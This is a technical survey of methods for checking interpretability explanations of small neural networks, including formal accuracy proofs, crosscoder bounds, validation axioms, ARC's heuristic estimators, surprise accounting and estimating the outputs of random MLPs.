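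A low bound can also result from a lack of skill in writing proofs. The explanation might be right and complete, but the researcher might have bounded two quantities separately when a better inequality would have kept them together. Conversely, a person or a program might find a short proof by trying many algebraic tricks, without learning how the model works. Gross and colleagues describe proof quality as evidence about understanding, but in both cases this evidence would mislead.

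They also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. The closest thing to one is that the direct path can't depend much on the query token, since replacing each of its rows with the average row hardly changes the bound. But this is also easy to see in a heat map of the table.

The most common objection is that the task is a toy and that people had to write the proofs by hand. Gross and colleagues reply that much of their effort went into making the bounds as high as possible, which a proof doesn't require. They don't claim to have solved how to scale interpretability. In their view, whatever makes a large model hard to write proofs about also makes it hard to understand, so a method that measures this difficulty is useful even when the bounds are poor. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to translate proofs into Lean, which suggests that some of the writing could become easier.

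### Modular addition

The networks that Yip and colleagues studied are a good test of the measure because other researchers already considered them well understood. Each network adds *a* and *b* and returns the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had found that such a network represents each number as angles on circles, at a few different frequencies. The MLP takes an angle proportional to half the sum and doubles it, giving an angle that corresponds to the whole sum.

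The earlier researchers had established this doubling by running the MLP on every pair of inputs. Such a check doesn't explain the MLP at all, according to the compression argument, so Yip and colleagues looked for a shorter one.

They found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency *k* and has an input phase *φ*, which is an offset along the circle. Its output phase is almost exactly 2*φ*. This pattern matches a formula from calculus:

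$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big) .$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero, and *c* is a possible answer. The right side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. The left side is the integral that the layer's 512 neurons approximate with rectangles. The curve's slope is at most 2 in the part of the calculation that needs a bound, so the rectangles' widths and positions are enough to bound the error for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

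Yip and colleagues trained 151 of these networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. They computed error bounds for those 100 networks at each of their main frequencies, which gave 358 cases. In 295 cases the actual errors were all below 10%, and the median proved bound was 40% of the integral's typical size, compared with 85% for a naive bound. The explanation roughly halves the error bound in most of the networks that fit the pattern, but it doesn't cover the other 51. The proof also concerns only the MLP's output, not the accuracy of the whole network.

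This study did produce a new insight, although not directly from a proof. The doubling mechanism predicts that the network should have low confidence in its answer for certain differences between *a* and *b*. A formula without that weakness fits the actual logits better (*R*² of 0.98, compared with 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker response in most neurons at twice their main frequency, which adds to the correct answer's score where the main signal is small.

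### Group operations

A stronger test is whether proofs can be used to decide between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* compares two explanations of how networks combine rearrangements. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to return the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both.

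According to one earlier explanation, each neuron corresponds to a block of related rearrangements, called a coset, such as all those that move the first object to the third place. When the combined rearrangement is outside its block, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the block. The newer, more specific explanation is that a neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the rearrangements permute among themselves. In the simplest case, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

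The researchers turned both explanations into proofs of the same form. Each proof builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and finds the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds every wrong one's. It then bounds how much the trained network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the trained network must be right on that pair of inputs. The newer explanation implies a symmetry that makes the idealized network's margin the same for every pair, so its proof can find the margin by running that network once instead of 14,400 times.

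The researchers trained 100 networks and obtained these results:

| Proof | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Newer explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | – |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks really did differ from the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all neurons in a group varied from neuron to neuron. Others lacked some of the neurons that the explanation requires. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7%.

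The failed proofs showed that the researchers didn't understand some of the networks, which other checks had missed. All 100 networks fit the general descriptions in the earlier work, so those descriptions couldn't identify the ones the researchers didn't understand. Support for the coset explanation had originally included causal interventions, in which researchers alter part of a network and see whether its output changes as predicted. The new study repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset explanation can't be true and got results in the same direction.

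The coset explanation may still be true despite its bound of zero, since the newer explanation implies the coset pattern. But the coset explanation leaves too much unspecified, including the exact weights within the limits it sets and the role of the bias. Worst-case replacement fills these gaps with values that overwhelm the margin. The researchers conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero is only weak evidence against one.

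Networks can encode rearrangements as four-by-four matrices in two ways, and the detailed account also solved the older puzzle of why they learn one much more often than the other. The more common encoding needs a set of only five vectors, while the rarer one needs ten. The network uses at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the common encoding needs at least 25 neurons and the rarer one at least 100.

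### Replacing hand-written proofs with crosscoders

For each new task in these studies, people had to design a new proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* sketches a general procedure that would work for any network with a trained crosscoder. The proof bounds how far the crosscoder's description of each layer can drift from the real activity. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error limit at layer *l*, then

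$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l .$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the description introduces at that layer. If every layer has a factor of 2 and a new error of 1, the limit after ten layers is 1,023.

Part of $\delta_l$ comes from features that act on the same neuron. To compute a layer's effect quickly, the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as errors. The size of these errors serves as a measure of how much the features interact. In a test on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder with 1,536 features, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at an average neuron.

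They then penalized such interactions while training the crosscoder. This raised the share to 60% with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. In another test, they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. A crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, while an ordinary crosscoder retained 10%.

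The procedure gives a meaningful bound for some individual MLP layers but none for the whole model. The researchers acknowledge that the errors are too large, and they regard the interaction measure as their main result. This changes the original proposal considerably, because the grade is now the size of one error term in a proof that doesn't yet work, rather than the length of a successful proof. Training to reduce the error term also makes it a less independent test. With a strong penalty, the features interact much less, but in the middle layer the full set of them recovers only half as much of the model's performance as an ordinary crosscoder's does.

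### Testing the steps of an explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a standard that doesn't require proofs. They write the explanation as a program and divide the program and the network into the same number of steps. They also need two translators, one that turns the network's internal activity into the program's symbols and another that turns symbols back into activity. The explanation then has to satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

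| Axiom | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | The internal states after one step, when the program starts that step from the network's own state |
| Prefix equivalence | The internal states after several steps, when the program has run from the beginning |
| Component replaceability | The final answers, after the program replaces one step of the network |
| Prefix replaceability | The final answers, after the program replaces every step up to some point |

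The agreement doesn't have to be perfect. Researchers run both on a sample of inputs and estimate the error rate, *ε*, with a confidence limit. They need to test whole sequences of steps because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 10% of inputs, the program could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that reads a logical formula with ten conditions on up to five true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of values satisfies all ten. They found that the first layer reads the conditions and that 34 neurons in the second respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. They wrote a detailed and a simple description of these neurons. The detailed one disagreed with the network's internal states on at most about 18% of formulas, and the simple one on at most 31%. For the final answers, the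 limits were 1.3% for the detailed description and 0.3% for the simple one. Someone who tested only the final answers would therefore have preferred the simple description, even though it was worse at predicting the neurons.

The results of these tests also depend on the analyst's choices. For a network that does modular addition, Palumbo and colleagues found no disagreement in their sample when they ignored internal differences that had no later effect. When they instead rounded one step's values to one decimal place, the error rate for the internal states rose to 100%. A translator can also do part of the computation itself, which would make a poor explanation look good unless researchers limit the translator's complexity.

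An explanation as complicated as the network could satisfy all of the axioms, but it wouldn't help produce a compact proof. But the axioms test whether an explanation's intermediate steps are right, which an accuracy bound can't do because it concerns only the answers. Sampling also takes far less work than designing a proof.

The two standards give very different results for the maximum-finding model. A two-step program that selects the largest number in the list and then outputs it would probably satisfy all four axioms with an error rate well below 1%. No one has published this test, but the program gives the same final answer as an average model on 99.92% of lists, and the model's attention is almost always highest on the number that the program selects. The basic quadratic proof relies on much the same account of the model but guarantees an accuracy of only 70%.

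Much of the difference comes from lists whose second-largest number is close to the largest. The explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" correctly predicts the model's answer for most lists like [63, 62, 20, 5], but it doesn't explain why the attention on 62 is too weak to change that answer. It might not even predict the model's answer for lists like [63, 62, 62, 62], which are so rare that a random sample of 10,000 lists would usually contain none. A proof has to show that the model answers each of these lists correctly or count it as an error.

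## Accuracy estimates that give up the worst case

If we only want to know how accurate the model usually is, we can work out what typically happens when the numbers in a list are random, instead of counting every unproved list as an error. Some ways of doing this still give a guarantee, while others give only a best guess.

### Guarantees, samples and best guesses

For lists of ten numbers, the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues gives an average lower bound of 0.914 on accuracy. If one of these models is tested on 10,000 random lists and makes 12 mistakes, its estimated accuracy is 0.9988, with a typical error of about 0.0003. From the same test, a researcher can be 99% confident that the model's accuracy is at least 0.9977.

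A heuristic estimate is derived from the model's weights, as a proof is, but it has neither a guarantee nor a stated probability of error. When the calculation depends on how two quantities vary together, the estimate treats them as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection. ARC points out that the estimate must be revised if someone later finds a connection, whereas a valid proof stays valid.

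### Bounding the share of bad lists

Gibson's blog post on the probabilistic method keeps the guarantee but takes advantage of the rarity of bad lists. For a given maximum *m* and wrong answer *a*, write $z_i$ for the push toward *a* from position *i*, including the exponential of its attention score. The model prefers *a* to *m* only if these pushes add up to more than zero. For any positive number *λ*,

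$$\Pr\Big(\sum_i z_i > 0\Big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda \sum_i z_i}\Big] \;=\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_i}\big] .$$

The inequality is called a Chernoff bound. It holds because the exponential is never negative and is greater than 1 whenever the sum is positive. The equality holds because the numbers in a random list are independent. The proof can therefore average over the possible tokens at each position separately, instead of considering every combination of tokens. Every positive *λ* gives a valid bound, so a computer can search for a value that makes the bound tight.

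Fixing the maximum makes the numbers slightly dependent, since at least one of them must equal it. Gibson handles this by treating each choice of positions for the maximum separately. He also replaces the position corrections to copying with a constant at least as large as any of them. Finally, he adds up the error probabilities for all the wrong answers. He expects this last step to make the estimate only slightly worse, because usually at most one wrong answer scores higher than the maximum.

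We can try the method on the simplified model with a slope of 1.236. Take lists of 20 numbers that end in their only 63, with the other 19 numbers drawn at random from 0 to 62. If we count the push from 63 toward the answer 62 as −1, each 62 contributes +0.29 and every other token contributes nothing. The model therefore answers 62 only if the list has at least four 62s, which happens with a probability of about 0.0002. With *λ* = 9, the Chernoff bound on this probability is

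$$e^{-9}\left(\frac{62}{63}+\frac{e^{0.29\times 9}}{63}\right)^{19} \approx 0.004 .$$

This is about 20 times the true probability, but it still proves that the model is right on 99.6% of these lists, since the other wrong answers add almost nothing. The cubic proof covers only 54% of the lists. It tests 19 copies of each smaller value, and because the tests for 62 and 61 both fail, it excludes every list that contains either number.

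Gibson's method counts adversarial lists as errors and proves that there are few of them. Although the method uses probabilities, the result is a proved bound. The only randomness is in the choice of lists, and accuracy is already an average over that choice. The independence that the method uses is a fact about the lists rather than an assumption about the model.

For each maximum, query token and wrong answer, the method averages over up to 64 tokens. This takes on the order of 64⁴ steps, about as many as there are lists of four numbers, so Gibson recommends the method for longer lists, where checking every list is impossible. The post derives the bound but gives no value for a trained model, so it doesn't show how much the method would improve on the cubic proof's 0.884 for lists of 20.

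### An estimate from the weights

Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, went further in January 2024 by assuming independence inside the model as well. His heuristic estimator is for a separately trained model that takes lists of ten numbers and has the usual width and vocabulary. According to ARC, the estimator roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them.

The estimator deals with each possible maximum in turn:

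1. For each query token, it uses the attention table and the position corrections to find two distributions, one for the maximum's attention score and one for the score of a randomly chosen smaller token.
2. It passes these through the softmax to get distributions of attention weights, and then averages over the query tokens.
3. It multiplies the weights by entries of the copying table and adds the direct path, which gives a distribution for each of the 64 logits.
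4. It converts the logits into probabilities with a second softmax and takes the average probability of the right answer.

The final estimate is the average of these results, weighted by how often each number is the maximum.

The estimator divides each distribution into ten equally likely bins and stores only the mean of each. To add two independent quantities, it forms all 100 sums of their bin means, sorts them and averages them in groups of ten.

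A two-bin example shows how the softmax step works. Suppose the list has three numbers, and set the exponential of the maximum's score to 1. Each smaller token is equally likely to be one or two below the maximum, so its exponential is about 0.3 or 0.1. If the two smaller tokens are independent, the four equally likely sums of their exponentials are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging these sums in pairs gives bins of 0.3 and 0.5. The attention on the maximum is then 1/1.3 = 0.77 in the first bin and 1/1.5 = 0.67 in the second, or 0.72 on average.

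However, Wu considers only lists whose numbers are all different. In the example, the two smaller tokens must then be one and two below the maximum, so their exponentials always add up to 0.4 and the attention on the maximum is always 0.71. Assuming independence gives nearly the right average but wrongly implies that the attention varies.

Later steps ignore stronger dependencies. A token's value determines both its attention weight and its row of the copying table, but the estimator combines the two as if one smaller token's row could be paired with another's weight. It also adds up the contributions of the ten attention weights as if the weights were independent, although they must sum to one. Finally, it treats the 64 logits as independent, although they all depend on the same weights.

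The bins also cause errors. Suppose the right answer leads its only serious rival by 10 points on 99% of lists and trails it by 5 points on the other 1%. The average probability of the right answer is then 0.990. With ten bins, the lowest bin mixes the bad lists with nine times as many good ones, so its mean lead is 8.5 points, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9998. The overall estimate is then 0.9999, which hides almost all of the failures. This may explain why using more bins consistently lowered the estimate in Wu's tests on five noisy versions of the model.

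### How close the estimate comes

The estimator puts the trained model's soft accuracy at 0.99992, and the true value is 0.99990. Soft accuracy is the average probability the model assigns to the right answer. A model that assigned the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every list would have a soft accuracy of 0.6 but an ordinary accuracy of 1. When a model answers wrongly, it assigns the right answer a probability of at most one half, so its error rate is at most twice the difference between 1 and its soft accuracy. A soft accuracy of 0.99990 therefore implies an ordinary accuracy of at least 0.9998.

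The close match alone is little evidence that the estimator is accurate, because a guess of exactly 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. The estimator misses about a fifth of the probability that the model assigns to wrong answers.

Wu's second test is more informative. It uses 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every weight, which makes them less accurate by varying amounts. On average, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points higher than the accuracy measured on 10,000 lists for each copy. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with this result and pointed out that the estimator has few adjustable parts and was designed without using its test results. But the test was favorable to the estimator because the noise was random and independent by construction. A flaw learned in training could violate the independence assumptions much more badly.

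Sampling is hard to beat on this test. For any quantity between 0 and 1, an average over 400 random lists has a typical error of at most 2.5 percentage points. A computer can run the model on 400 lists in a few milliseconds, while Wu's estimator takes about three seconds.

The restriction to lists without repeated numbers also makes the task easier. Only about 48% of random lists of ten qualify. The restriction excludes repeated runners-up, which can together draw more attention than the maximum, and lists of only very small numbers, because the maximum of ten different numbers can't be one of the nine smallest tokens. The estimate therefore doesn't test the two kinds of failure that the mechanism most clearly predicts. The models and measures also differ, so we can't directly compare 0.99992 with the cubic proof's bound of 0.914.

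### Surprise accounting

An accurate estimate might be a coincidence, or it might rely on so many looked-up values that it explains nothing. ARC proposes to measure this by surprise accounting, which asks how surprising the model's behavior remains once we have the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation} .$$

An event with probability *p* has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. The explanation's own surprise is the number of things that had to work out for no apparent reason. The two parts correspond to a proof's length and its tightness. Because both are measured in bits, we can add them to get a single grade, which Gross and colleagues' measure does not provide.

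ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The question is why it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
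| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The explanation in the last row is complete. One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, and either a statement or its opposite must be true. The pattern of NOT gates hardly reduces the total by itself, but the full explanation needs it.

ARC judges whether an explanation is good enough by comparing its total surprise with a budget, the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. For a trained network, Wu takes this budget to be roughly the number of weights, about 8,500 for the model with lists of ten. The budget should be lower if the model works just as well after small changes to its weights, because training then didn't have to set them precisely.

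Wu hadn't done the full accounting but strongly suspected that the estimator exceeds the budget. This is likely because it uses the actual entries of tables with more than 13,000 values in total, without an explanation of why they have those values. Even at one bit each, the entries would take more bits than the budget allows.

Wu suggests starting with a naive prediction of a distribution and counting only the difference between it and the one actually used. For instance, if someone predicts that a coin is fair but it lands heads 75% of the time, the correction takes about 0.19 bits per toss, while recording every result of a fair coin would take one bit per toss. Wu wasn't sure that this reduction would be enough.

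### Matching random sampling

ARC has since focused on a more practical test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal that an estimate from the weights should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. If the computation is equal to running the network *N* times, the requirement is

$$(\text{estimate}-\text{true average})^2 \le \frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N} .$$

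The right side is the average squared error of an estimate from *N* random samples. ARC conjectures that some explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's length, always makes this possible. The explanation doesn't have to be understandable to a person. The estimator also has to do well on average over a range of randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

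The estimate must also be mechanistic, meaning that it follows from the network's structure. Suppose an analysis of the weights suggests that a network outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the same output on the others.

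Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. In one of ARC's examples, a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸.

### Small networks that find the second-largest number

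ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, tests this goal on trained models with 8 to 1,408 weights. The models ARC has studied longest are recurrent neural networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a small set of internal values, called hidden neurons. The numbers are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
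|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

The smallest network has to identify the smaller of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. It uses the sign of $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which region of the plane the inputs are in. Where the two numbers are nearly equal, the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the boundary between the network's two answers is at a tiny angle to the correct boundary, $x_0=x_1$. The error rate is the fraction of a full circle between the two boundaries, about 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

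This explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions for another 4, and finding them almost equal in two more regions for 22. ARC considers it plausible that training had to supply about that many bits of optimization, so it regards this network as fully understood.

The network with 432 weights contains a different way to find a maximum. Two of its 16 neurons approximately follow these rules, where *x* is the next number in the list:

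$$h_2 \leftarrow h_2+h_4, \qquad h_4 \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4) .$$

Both neurons start at zero and update at the same time. If the list begins 0.4, 1.1, 0.7, the pair $(h_2, h_4)$ becomes (0, 0.4), then (0.4, 0.7), then (1.1, 0). Their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unlike the attention head, these neurons compare each new number with the previous maximum and keep the larger.

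Three further neurons use this result to compute the largest number when one recent number is left out. This helps to find the second-largest number, which becomes the largest when the maximum is left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network. It also had no way to deal with the errors in its approximate descriptions, so it couldn't use the descriptions to estimate accuracy adequately.

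The maximum-finding transformer has almost 20 times as many weights as the 432-weight recurrent network but is much better understood. Its attention head applies one softmax to a list, whereas the recurrent network applies ReLU to 16 neurons after each of ten numbers. The number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC offers the recurrent network as an open challenge and proposes the same kind of test Wu used, adding noise to the weights and measuring the average squared error of the estimates.

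### Random networks

Progress has been faster on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for MLPs with random weights. The method tracks the means of the neurons' values from layer to layer, along with cumulants, which are statistics that describe how the values vary together. It therefore accounts for some of the relationships between values that Gabriel Wu's estimator ignores.

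For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and around 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also works well for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error below 30%, even though that many samples would usually contain no such event.

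These methods have good guarantees only for random weights. Wu and colleagues suggest separating a trained network's weights into a structured part that training has selected and a remainder to treat as random. Gross and colleagues similarly split the attention table into a leading term and leftover terms, but they found that the leftover terms weren't completely random. Wu and colleagues leave adapting the methods to trained networks for future work, and expect that it will require a record of how training changed the weights.

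In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. ARC acknowledged that good estimates for trained networks are difficult even for tiny models. The contest's first phase used networks with 32 layers, and a participant, jamesrahenry, wrote in a blog post that well-designed sampling was still the best approach in that phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) set a deadline of October 17, 2026 and announced wider networks with half as many layers, which should suit ARC's methods better.

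ARC's plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behavior they explain, so that a search similar to training could find both. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director puts the chance of this below 50%. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding such explanations automatically for trained models.
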